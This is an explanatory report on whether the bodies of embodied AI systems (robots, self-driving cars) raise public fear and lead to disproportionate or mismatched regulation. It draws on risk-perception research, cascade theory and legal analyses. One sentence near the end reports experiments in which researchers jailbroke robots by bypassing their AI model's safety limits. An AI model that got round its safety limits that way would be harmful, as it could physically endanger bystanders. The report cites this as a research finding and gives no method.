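# Does the physical form of AI systems shape public fear of AI and its regulation?

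## What counts as physical form, and how fear, trust and risk are measured

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine body. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, four-legged police robots and humanoids. Chatbots and programs that screen job applications are not embodied, although they may run on similar software. People who meet an embodied system in the street see its body before they know anything about its software. One question is whether the body changes how much people fear or trust the system, apart from what the system can do. Another is whether such fear leads governments to write rules that are stricter than the danger warrants or that address the wrong danger.

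Most of the experiments come from human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people respond to robots. The textbook *Human–Robot Interaction* (Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as a joint effort of engineers, psychologists, sociologists and designers. It covers self-driving cars, security robots and robots that a person operates from a distance. Remote-controlled machines fall outside embodied AI when a human makes all the decisions, but a passer-by usually cannot tell who is deciding, so reactions to them still count as evidence about physical form.

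### Size, human likeness and having a body

Physical form means the visible body of an AI system: its size, shape, likeness to a human or animal, and way of moving. Discussions of frightening robots tend to conflate three variables that need to be tested separately.

Size means the machine's height, bulk and weight. It directly affects safety, because a heavier robot hits harder at the same speed.

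A humanoid has a roughly human body plan but is plainly a machine, while an android imitates a real person as closely as its makers can manage. Researchers use the word "anthropomorphism" both for human likeness in a machine's design and for people's habit of attributing human traits to machines. People do this even with machines that have no human features, such as the disc-shaped vacuum cleaners that some owners name.

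Embodied AI differs from software on a screen in having a body. An experiment that compares a tall humanoid with a short one gives no information about this difference, because both machines have bodies.

Real robots seldom differ in only one of these respects. *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2022) cites an experiment in which people judged an android significantly less safe than a humanoid, and also less safe than Keepon, a robot without a human shape. But Keepon fits on a desk, and an android with adult proportions is several times as tall, so the comparison with Keepon doesn't show whether people reacted to the android's human likeness, its size or both. To find out, a researcher has to change one variable and hold the others fixed, for instance by showing people the same humanoid design at two heights.

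### The psychometric model of perceived risk

Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, as distinct from measured harm. The usual tool for studying it is the psychometric model, which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues introduced in 1978 with a list of 30 activities and technologies. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 US residents and kept the procedure almost unchanged. Some participants first ranked the 30 hazards by the risk of dying from them and gave each a number, with 10 for the least risky item and 20 for anything twice as risky. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then stated whether each risk was too high and, if so, how many times safer the activity would have to become. Finally they rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales. The ratings for two familiar hazards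 show how far apart the answers can lie:

| Scale, 1 to 7 | Bicycles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Dread (7 = gut-level dread) | 1.61 | 5.28 |
| Catastrophe (7 = kills many at once) | 2.33 | 5.97 |
| Control (7 = skill or care can avert harm) | 5.42 | 2.19 |
| Choice (7 = involuntary) | 1.82 | 5.08 |
| Severity (7 = certain to be fatal) | 3.42 | 5.71 |
| Delay (7 = harm comes later) | 3.14 | 4.39 |
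| Familiarity (7 = old) | 6.42 | 3.73 |
| Unknown to those exposed (7 = not known) | 2.22 | 3.59 |
| Unknown to science (7 = not known) | 2.29 | 2.47 |

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. A hazard that people see as uncontrollable, for example, also tends to get a high rating for dread. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, reduces such overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions, called factors, and here two are enough. The dread factor groups hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or imposed without consent. The unknown factor groups hazards that seem new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. In the repeat study, the two factors together accounted for 84% of the variance in the average ratings. Nuclear power was at the high end of the dread factor and bicycles were near the low end. Nuclear power had also been an outlier on the unknown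 factor in 1978, but it ranked tenth of the 30 hazards in the repeat study, whose participants answered in 2013.

The list contained no robots, but *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) has since used the model for 71 scenarios about AI. A delivery robot would probably get a mixed profile. It is new, and pedestrians do not choose to share the pavement with it, but it is unlikely to kill many people at once.

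In the early 1980s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier laypeople thought it, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation. Experts in the same research judged risk largely by annual deaths. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first among the 30 hazards, whereas experts ranked it twentieth.

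Slovic and colleagues also found that an accident's death toll poorly predicts public reaction. They asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents, including a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people, and a new car model whose steering fails and kills three. The women attributed more suffering to accidents with more deaths, but their own worry and the effort they wanted put into prevention rose with how much the accident revealed about future danger. In a second study, 78 students rated how far an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning of worse to come. These ratings correlated at .92 with a combination of the dread and unknown factors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. By this reasoning, a single injury from an unfamiliar machine could worry the public more than many injuries from ordinary cars.

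The model should be checked before it is applied to robots, partly because most of its correlations compare hazards, using ratings averaged over many people. Across 30 hazards, average dread correlated at .68 with average perceived risk. When Slovic and colleagues took one hazard at a time and compared the 95 individuals who had rated it, the correlation averaged only .19. The correlation between perceived risk and the wish to see the risk reduced likewise fell from .81 to .43. Some of the drop is an artefact, since careless answers and personal habits in using a scale cancel out in averages but not in single ratings. Even so, the model is better at explaining why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles than why one person fears a given robot more than another person does. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm*, a critique of the whole approach, makes the broader objection that the model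 leaves most of the variance in perceived risk unexplained.

The link between perceived risk and the demand for action is also less certain than the early work suggested. In the 1978 study, the two correlated at .75 in one group of participants and .66 in the other. Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of .25 and .19, neither of which they could distinguish from zero, although the dread factor still predicted perceived risk. Their participants gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, but on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk. Motor vehicles scored 50, and the participants who had rated risks wanted them nearly eight times safer. The instructions described an unacceptable risk as one that calls for serious action such as legislation, so the result counts against the assumption that fear turns into demand for rules. But the sample was small and the hazards were old ones,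 many of which regulation has already made safer, so the result may not hold for new machines.

How the measures group into factors can also vary with the risk being studied. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied the nine measures to Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophe, dread and fatality stayed together in every case, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half of the risks. Pedestrians don't choose their exposure to pavement robots, which are rarely deadly, so it would be prudent to ask about consent separately.

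### How researchers measure responses to robots

The psychometric model suits comparisons between whole technologies. HRI researchers more often study how people respond to a particular machine, and have developed their own instruments for this. Akalin and colleagues sort the methods for assessing perceived safety into questionnaires, physiological sensing and behavioural measures.

Researchers often use three questionnaires. In the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, people rate how much they agree with 14 statements about robots in general, on topics such as working with them, their influence on society and whether they might have emotions. The scale measures the attitude a person brings to an encounter, which is useful as a baseline but of little help in assessing any one design.

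On the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), participants rate how well 18 adjectives fit a specific robot. Six of these make up the discomfort score: scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful and aggressive. A robot can therefore get a fairly high discomfort score for being strange and awkward, even if nobody expects it to hurt them.

The Godspeed questionnaires measure anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Their developers defined perceived safety as how much danger users perceive and how comfortable they feel during the interaction. But participants rate their own emotional state, on scales such as anxious to relaxed and agitated to calm, so a low score shows that they felt uneasy but not that they thought an injury was likely.

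Trust, the willingness to rely on a system, is a separate concept, but in practice it overlaps with feeling safe. Akalin and colleagues had 27 young adults play a quiz game with a robot, which they used to make the participants uncomfortable, take control away from them or give them reasons to distrust it. Ratings of comfort, control and trust all correlated with perceived safety, so a change in any one score may reflect a general good or bad impression of the machine.

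Measuring behaviour avoids some of the problems of self-report. Approach distance is how close a person walks to a robot, or how close they let it come before stopping it. Compliance is whether people follow a robot's instructions or advice, and researchers often treat it as a sign of trust. Both measures are ambiguous, since someone may stand back from a tall robot to see all of it, or obey a security robot because it is intimidating. Physiological data have similar limits. Akalin and colleagues predicted their participants' safety ratings better from these data than from facial expressions, but they cite an earlier experiment in which heart rate was unrelated to people's reported sense of security.

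None of these measures records which rules a person would support. Researchers who find that people are very uncomfortable with a humanoid robot still have to ask them separately whether they want a ban, a speed limit or no rule at all.

When a study finds a difference between groups, the effect size measures how large it is, which is separate from how confident one can be that it is real. A common measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

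### Pictures, videos, virtual reality and live robots

How a study presents a machine to participants also affects what it can show. Pictures are cheap, so a researcher can show hundreds of designs to thousands of people. They work reasonably well for faces and body shape, but they have no movement or sound, and a two-metre robot and a toy look about the same height on a laptop screen. Videos add movement and show every participant the same performance, but the machine still cannot touch the viewer, and how close it appears depends on the camera rather than the participant.

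Virtual reality can show a robot at full scale in the participant's own space. It also lets researchers change the robot's size while keeping everything else constant, which is hard to do with real machines. Akalin and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which virtual robots of varying shape, size and motion picked up and placed objects. The main limitation is the lack of physical danger, since participants know that a virtual arm cannot strike them. People also tend to misjudge distances in a headset.

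Experiments with live robots come closest to a real encounter in public, because the robot has weight, makes noise and can cause harm. However, the samples are usually small, and researchers can test only the designs their laboratory owns. Participants also have reason to assume that the researchers have made the encounter safe. A pedestrian who finds a delivery robot blocking the pavement has no such assurance, so even live experiments may understate the fear people feel outside the laboratory.

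### Disproportionate and mismatched rules

Fear can influence a rule without making it bad. A frightened public may ask for the same speed limit that an engineer would choose from accident figures. A critic has to show a fault in the rule itself, and two such faults are relevant to physical form.

A rule is disproportionate if it imposes a larger burden, relative to the harm it prevents, than rules for similar dangers do. Suppose a town requires ten million euros of liability insurance for each delivery robot but none for cargo bicycles, which are heavier and faster, use the same pavement and injure more people per kilometre. The robot rule addresses a real danger, but it is disproportionate because the town requires no insurance for the more dangerous bicycles.

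A mismatched rule targets a feature or danger other than the one that causes the harm. Suppose a warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand because its maker didn't limit its grip force, and the government responds by banning humanlike faces on warehouse robots. The ban may cost very little, since few such robots have faces, but it leaves the grip as dangerous as before.

A rule can be both disproportionate and mismatched, but showing each fault takes different evidence. A critic needs figures for cost and injury, and a comparable machine or activity, to show that a rule is disproportionate, but needs to know what caused the harm to show that it is mismatched.

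## The argument that robot bodies lead to excessive rules

The strongest case for expecting disproportionate or mismatched rules for embodied AI is a four-step causal chain. It combines research on public fear of toxic waste, pesticides and nuclear power with more recent warnings about self-driving cars and robots.

1. The machine's physical form raises its perceived risk. This requires people to judge a system more dangerous because of its size, human likeness or body, and not only because it is new or because they distrust its software.
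2. Higher perceived risk raises the demand for restriction. This requires frightened people to want government action. Crossing the street or refusing to buy a robot would not be enough.
3. The demand changes the rules. This requires officials to adopt or tighten a rule that they would otherwise have left alone.
4. The new rules are disproportionate or mismatched. This requires fear to push officials beyond what the harm justifies, or towards a feature that does not cause it.

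All four have to hold for physical form to produce bad rules. If each had a 70% chance of holding once the previous ones did, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%.

### How a feeling can affect perceived risk

A robot's appearance could raise its perceived risk through the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a hazard by how good or bad it makes them feel. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson, 2000) uses this heuristic to explain why people who think a technology is very beneficial usually also think it is safe. This is puzzling because societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless, so among the remaining ones, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. The pattern in people's judgments makes sense if they judge both risk and benefit from one overall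 feeling.

In the first of two experiments, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which should have made them rely less on analysis and more on feelings. The average correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 for these students and −0.12 for those with no time limit. In the second experiment, US students read short texts about three technologies. After they read a text that described nuclear power as low in risk, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text gave no information about benefits.

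Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. They found the same inverse relationship, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. They also pointed out that neither the original experiment nor their own shows that feelings produce the relationship, since another kind of reasoning could have the same result.

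Neither team tested robots, so applying the affect heuristic to physical form is an inference. It is plausible because a pedestrian who meets a robot has about as little time to think as the hurried students did. If a machine's bulk or face makes people uneasy, they may conclude that it is dangerous and useless, and so see little to lose from a ban. But the same shortcut would make a small robot with a friendly face seem safer than it is, which could lead to rules that are too lax.

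### Why a low probability may not reassure people

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that when an outcome provokes strong emotions, people often concentrate on how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. This could lead people who find robots frightening to support a ban that they might oppose if they took into account how rarely robots hurt anyone. Someone may accept that a delivery robot will almost certainly never injure a child, and still want it off the pavement because the thought of such an injury is so upsetting.

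Sunstein's clearest evidence comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment. Some faced a chance of losing $20, and others a chance of an electric shock that was painful but not dangerous. The median answers were:

| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
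| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the bad outcome was almost certain, people offered less to avoid the shock than to avoid the loss, so they apparently considered the shock less bad. When the outcome was unlikely, they offered seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss. If their offers had fallen in proportion to the probability, they would have offered about 18 cents to avoid a 1% chance of the loss and 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of the shock. They actually offered more than five times that amount for the loss and about 70 times that amount for the shock.

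Sunstein also ran an experiment in which a vivid hazard and a plain one were meant to have the same expected harm (probability multiplied by severity). He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. For a risk of one in a million, students who read a plain description offered $71.25 on average, while those who read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful offered $132.95. For a risk of one in 100,000, the averages were $194.44 and $241.30.

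These sums could lead to a disproportionate rule. In a town of a million people, the smaller risk would cause one cancer, and residents would pay $71 million to prevent it after reading the plain description or $133 million after reading the vivid one. The larger risk would cause ten cancers, and residents would pay about $19 million per cancer after the plain description or $24 million after the vivid one. A government that followed their wishes would spend nearly four times as much per cancer on the smaller risk after the plain description, and more than five times as much after the vivid one.

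The arsenic experiment is only weak evidence for the effect of vividness. It had so few students that neither the higher offers after the vivid description nor the lower sensitivity to probability was statistically significant. The vivid wording may also have led some students to imagine a worse cancer, which would mean the expected harm was not the same. Sunstein cites further support from Peter Sandman and colleagues, whose participants faced an identical risk from either nuclear waste or radon, a natural radioactive gas. Those in the nuclear-waste case felt much more threatened and intended more strongly to act. The difference was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold increase in risk.

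Sunstein expects people to demand government action whenever a bad outcome is vivid and upsetting, even if it is improbable. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, add that governments neglect probabilities too, because officials are human and respond to public pressure. But people do not always demand such action, as Fox-Glassman and Weber's results for handguns showed. People also treat some small risks as if they were zero. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying on a single trip was 0.00000025. People might be similarly indifferent to pavement robots until an accident gives them a vivid picture of the harm.

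### How alarm spreads and reaches lawmakers

People tend to think an event more likely if they can easily recall examples of it, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how this can turn a local worry into a national demand for law. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people with doubts keep quiet, or express alarm they do not feel, to avoid disapproval. Both fill public discussion with examples of the danger, which makes it easier to recall and therefore more believable. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and people who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

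Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978, after alarming reports in the local newspaper, a resident named Lois Gibbs began going door to door to organise protests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had confirmed low levels of carcinogens but did not consider them threatening. The state nevertheless declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980, before the EPA had completed its peer review, someone leaked a study that found chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. President Carter then ordered the relocation of 700 more families. In polls from the time, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which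 called for $1.6 billion in spending over five years. Scientists later rejected the chromosome study as flawed, and follow-up research found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

Officials who doubt the danger have reason to go along with the alarm. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, officials who apparently did not suspect terrorism avoided saying so because a denial would have seemed callous. The government adopted security measures that cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Investigators had found no evidence of a bomb or missile, so the measures were a poor match for that crash. Kuran and Sunstein think the measures may even have caused deaths by making flying more expensive and leading some people to drive, which is more dangerous.

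These cases can be interpreted in other ways. The EPA had begun drafting a law on waste sites before the news coverage of Love Canal, although Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to its passage. They accept that readers may think the evidence in a given case justified the response, and they note that cascades can also draw attention to serious problems the public has neglected.

Their examples do not include robots, but a cascade about robots could start if a union of couriers worried about their jobs circulated a video of a robot knocking over a child. A councillor who replied with injury statistics would risk seeming indifferent to children's safety. Officials may also have their own reasons to act. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes an "action bias" in governments, which is especially likely when officials can get credit for responding.

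### Why one robot injury could alarm the public

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposes a framework for explaining why some accidents set off a chain of wider effects when most do not. News of an event passes through scientists, journalists, activists, public agencies and friends, who leave out some details and add their own interpretations. People respond to the version that reaches them, and their responses have further effects, such as lower sales or new regulation, which can spread to organisations that had no part in the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, for example, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, and French producers lost sales too. The same process can weaken concern, as it has for radon and smoking.

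Slovic and colleagues found that people's worry depends less on an accident's death toll than on what it seems to reveal about future danger. Researchers call an accident a signal event if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of a small nuclear reactor accident, which can cause more alarm than a deadly train wreck if it suggests that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic impact, and that the strength of amplification varied systematically with the characteristics of the risk.

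Kasperson and colleagues did not apply the idea to robots, but an injury caused by a robot could be a signal event for several reasons. Bystanders or the robot's own cameras can film it, and dramatic material is a powerful source of amplification. The footage shows a particular machine causing the harm, and people can blame the company behind it. By contrast, a job applicant may never learn that a faulty screening program rejected them. An injury also suggests that other units share the fault, because robots that run the same software may all make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas one cyclist's carelessness reveals little about other cyclists.

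Reactions to self-driving cars fit this account. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, note that every major news organisation covered the first death involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in May 2016. None of the other 40,200 US road deaths that year received as much coverage. Uber withdrew its self-driving cars from every test city after one killed a pedestrian near Phoenix in 2018, according to Brookings' *What Uber’s autonomous vehicle fatality tells us about the future of place*. Uber may have had legal or commercial reasons, but withdrawing all the cars makes particular sense if they might share a fault.

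Alarm can thus end the use of a product without any change in the rules. Kuran and Sunstein describe a similar outcome for Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples. An environmental group estimated in 1989 that it would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, but demand for apples had already collapsed. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States before regulators banned it.

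The public may also react too little. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that people blamed an automated car less when its human driver had also made a mistake. The paper raises the concern that the public will then put too little pressure on regulators. If the same is true of robots, an injury by a machine with a human supervisor will lead to less pressure than one by a machine that works alone.

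### Nuclear power as a precedent

In 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released radioactive material. Kasperson and colleagues thought the release was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. Operators also shut down and restarted their plants more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of a reactor's operation. If the extra checks caused more harm than they prevented, the response was counterproductive as well as disproportionate. Kasperson (2012) later wrote in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* that strong public reactions to events that experts consider minor are especially common where low-level radiation is involved.

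People disagree about whether nuclear regulation became excessive. Those who think it did can point to the small direct harm at Three Mile Island and the large costs that followed, and Sunstein attributes much of the gap between public and expert opinion on nuclear power to probability neglect. Defenders of strict rules can answer that the death toll of one accident is a poor guide to the danger of a worse one. The industry's safety record may also result from the rules. Even the text that Finucane and colleagues used to make nuclear power seem safer attributed that record partly to federal monitoring and regulation.

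Researchers also disagree about what would count as an overreaction. Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a "true" risk that public responses distort, and they describe amplification as a way for society to correct technical assessments that are too narrow. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) criticise Sunstein's account of irrational fear from a cultural perspective. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* criticises the amplification framework for leaving unclear whether the media coverage or the risk grows. Settling the dispute about nuclear rules would require knowing what each rule cost, how many deaths it prevented and how many people died from the energy sources that replaced nuclear power. Three Mile Island is therefore better evidence that alarm changes rules than that the resulting rules are excessive.

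The nuclear comparison is also poor evidence about physical form. Radiation is invisible, and the image Kasperson and colleagues connect with nuclear energy is the mushroom cloud, not the shape of a reactor. Unlike a nuclear plant, a delivery robot cannot contaminate a region, so even a shocking accident may not cause as much dread.

### Warnings about self-driving cars and robots

Shariff and colleagues apply much of this argument to self-driving cars. They expect heavy coverage of crashes to make the cars seem more dangerous than they are, through the availability and affect heuristics. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes similar mistakes, would add to the effect. Politicians might then "enact suffocating restrictions", nervous buyers and large jury awards could also slow adoption, and lives would be lost as a result. *Human Biases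 Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) repeats the psychological argument but emphasises the threat to the cars' financial viability. Both works predict an overreaction without documenting an excessive rule.

Shariff and colleagues advise legislators to resist public fear of unlikely dangers. If legislators must act, they suggest considering "fear placebos", which are visible, cheap measures that calm people without reducing the benefits of self-driving cars. A fear placebo is itself a mismatched rule, since it addresses the fear rather than the cause of the crashes, but its low cost may still make it preferable to a ban.

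People take their worries about self-driving cars to regulators. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analysed public comments to a California regulator about paid driverless rides in San Francisco. Commenters expected the cars to harm safety, traffic and the economy, among other things. They chose to write in, so their views may not represent the city's. The study also cites research suggesting that people hold automated cars to a higher safety standard than human drivers. Someone who does so could support stricter rules for a self-driving car without overestimating its danger.

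*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article about new technology in general, argues that the instinct to legislate often "outruns its justification". *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that smart machines seem too similar to humans for comfort, and that such fears could lead to regulations that deprive people of advances in health, manufacturing and transport. But the similarity it describes is in intelligence, which a chatbot could have without a robot body.

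Support for robot-specific regulation is not always a sign of fear. Reason's *Regulatory Robophobia* criticises the legal scholar Ryan Calo's proposal for a federal robotics commission, but according to the article, Calo wants one because he thinks older agencies lack expertise and robotics may need investment and coordination.

The claim that a machine's body starts the process leading to excessive rules is still an inference. A self-driving car looks much like any other car, so Shariff and colleagues say the expected overreaction would come from novelty, media coverage and distrust of algorithms.

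## Three replies: justified caution, other causes, and the wrong target

Even if robot bodies frighten people, the rules that follow might be sensible, or they might have other causes. Or lawmakers' real mistake might be neglecting AI that has no body. These replies challenge different parts of the four-step chain.

People who defend caution can accept that a machine's form raises its perceived risk and that public demand changes the rules. They deny the fourth step, that the rules are disproportionate or mismatched. People who emphasise jobs, public space or trade rivalry mainly deny the third step, because they think officials would have adopted the same rules even if nobody had feared robots. People who consider software more dangerous than robots can accept the first three steps, but they see a different mistake from the one the fourth step describes. Even a reasonable robot rule may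 take up time that lawmakers needed for AI without a body.

### Public values and the risk to bystanders

A robot can injure people who never agreed to share a space with it. The owner of a delivery robot accepts some risk in exchange for income, and the customer gets a meal, but a passing pedestrian bears risk and gets nothing in return. Someone can object to this arrangement without believing that injuries are common.

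Slovic regards such objections as reasonable. He argues that laypeople's idea of risk is "much richer than that of experts", who mostly count deaths. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, a critical review of Slovic's collected essays, lists seven features that make a risk less acceptable to the public even if expected deaths stay the same. Five, including dread and lack of choice, also appear on the psychometric scales, and the other two are unfair distribution and danger to future generations. Pavement robots have at least three of the seven: novelty, lack of choice and unfair distribution. On this view, a town could reasonably set stricter rules for robots than for bicycles even if both injured the same number of people.

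How much stricter the rules should be is a separate question. The EPA once tested the effect of adding 7% to the monetary value of the risk from arsenic in drinking water, to account for people's lack of choice and control. An adjustment of that size would justify slightly stricter rules for robots, but not a ten-million-euro insurance requirement that doesn't apply to cargo bicycles.

In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, the philosopher Sabine Roeser accepts that intuition is a bad guide to how large a risk is, but defends it as a guide to whether the risk is morally acceptable. Discussions of risk often confuse these two judgments. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, she adds that fear, sympathy and compassion help people notice questions of fairness and autonomy that technical assessments overlook. A wheelchair user who is angry that a robot is blocking the only ramp may be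 right that this is unfair without knowing how often robots hurt anyone.

This defence applies only to feelings that respond to something morally relevant. Unease at a robot's stare or odd gait is not evidence of an injustice, so Roeser's argument supports rules about consent and access to the pavement better than it supports rules about appearance.

### Sunstein's answer to "rival rationality"

Slovic claims that the public has a "rival rationality" that deserves as much respect as the experts'. Sunstein replies that the evidence does not show that the seven features cause people's fears. Researchers, not participants, chose the features. Someone who wrongly believes that pesticides kill huge numbers of people will probably also rate them high on dread and lack of control, so the ratings may result from a factual error.

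Some of Slovic's own results are hard to explain by values alone. Among 90 hazards, people ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th, although users choose both. They ranked pesticides seventh and food preservatives 35th. They also overestimated deaths from tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from asthma and diabetes.

Sunstein prefers an explanation from Howard Margolis. In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, Margolis challenges the prevailing view that laypeople disagree with experts because laypeople take more into account. As Sunstein describes it, laypeople often see a technology's dangers but not its benefits, whereas experts see both. For example, parents in New York demanded that asbestos be removed from schools, although experts thought the risk was small. The parents turned against the work when they learned that it would close the schools for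 weeks. If people react to robots in the same way, support for a ban should fall once they learn what they would lose, such as cheap deliveries for residents who cannot leave home.

Sunstein also finds the features too vague. "Dread" may be just another word for fear, in which case it cannot explain fear. Choice is a matter of degree, so he suggests asking whether people know about a risk and how difficult or expensive it is to avoid. By that standard, a pavement robot imposes little on a pedestrian who can step aside but much more on a blind pedestrian who may not notice it.

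The two sides partly agree. Sunstein calls experts "genuinely obtuse" if they look only at the number of lives at stake. He thinks it reasonable to pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause unusual suffering or mainly threaten children, and he wants policy to include public values that survive reflection. The two sides still disagree, largely about whose judgment should guide policy. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing public perceptions as "bounded rationality", meaning the limits of human reasoning. Sunstein thinks governments should follow the statistical evidence when the public has its facts wrong.

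Roeser's distinction suggests using injury data to determine how dangerous robots are and involving the public in deciding which dangers are acceptable. But a single feeling can shape both judgments, as the affect heuristic implies. Sunstein proposes separating them by asking people how many deaths they expect from each hazard. If people's estimates match those of experts but they still disagree with the experts about what to do, the disagreement is probably about values. It is probably about facts if their fears follow their own mistaken estimates.

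### Gaps in the law

A different defence of caution is based on the machines and the law rather than public opinion. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) divide the machines' risks into four classes and compare them with existing law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

| Risk class | Harms | What a body adds | Main gaps in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate attacks, accidents | The machine can hit, cut or crush people | No certification suited to robots that move freely between homes, shops and streets |
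| Informational | Loss of privacy, misinformation | Cameras and microphones follow people around | Unclear how a passer-by can refuse recording, or who controls the data |
| Economic | Lost jobs, inequality, concentration of power | Automation extends to more physical work | Few relevant laws, with limited protection for displaced workers |
| Social | Bias, unclear liability, lack of transparency, unhealthy attachment | Physical presence may deepen attachment, and biased decisions can injure | Little law on attachment, and no settled answer on who pays when a fully autonomous robot does harm |

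The law is strongest on physical and informational risks. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, creates a legal role, typically filled by the manufacturer or fleet operator, that carries liability while a car drives itself. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers safety issues from unsafe materials to emergency stops, and requires that a machine not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". That requirement is workable for a welding arm but much harder to apply to a humanoid marketed as doing whatever its owner asks.

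Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety tests and certification before robots go on sale, with stricter tests for an autonomous limousine than for a toy. They also want clearer rules on monitoring robots after sale. They complain, for instance, that the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep certain safety data for a year while the EU's AI Act specifies at least six months. This example is weak, since a company that kept the data for a year would seem to satisfy both. A more serious problem is that the EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in important automated decisions, but nobody has explained how a person could use that right during a physical confrontation with a robot.

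Home robots pose a similar problem in American households. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, points out that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission designed its frameworks for products that stay much the same after they leave the factory. A home robot may learn from its owner and receive frequent software updates, so a test before sale is a less reliable guide to how it will behave a year later.

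But a gap in the law does not show that people have been injured. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. They also cite experiments in which researchers "jailbroke" robots by bypassing the safety limits of the underlying AI model. Many of the other harms they describe are forecasts. They share some of the concern about overreaction. They expect a dramatic accident or breakthrough to push embodied AI up the political agenda, and warn that new laws written without regard to existing ones could make robots less safe.

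### Liu's account of governance lag

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, denies that there is a regulatory vacuum, whereas Perlo and colleagues see an "alarming policy vacuum". Liu is concerned about the delay between a measurable change in how companies use embodied AI and an official response that can deal with the consequences. This delay has three parts, which the example of a warehouse can illustrate.

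If mobile robots take over the transport of goods while employees continue to pick and pack, employment statistics still show the same jobs, even though the workers' tasks, pace and hours have changed. Liu calls this failure to see the change observational lag. Institutional lag occurs when officials see the change but may have no suitable response, because labour agencies deal with jobs and firms, not with tasks inside a job. In distributive lag, the robots' owners profit early, while help for workers arrives late, often only after they have formally lost their jobs.

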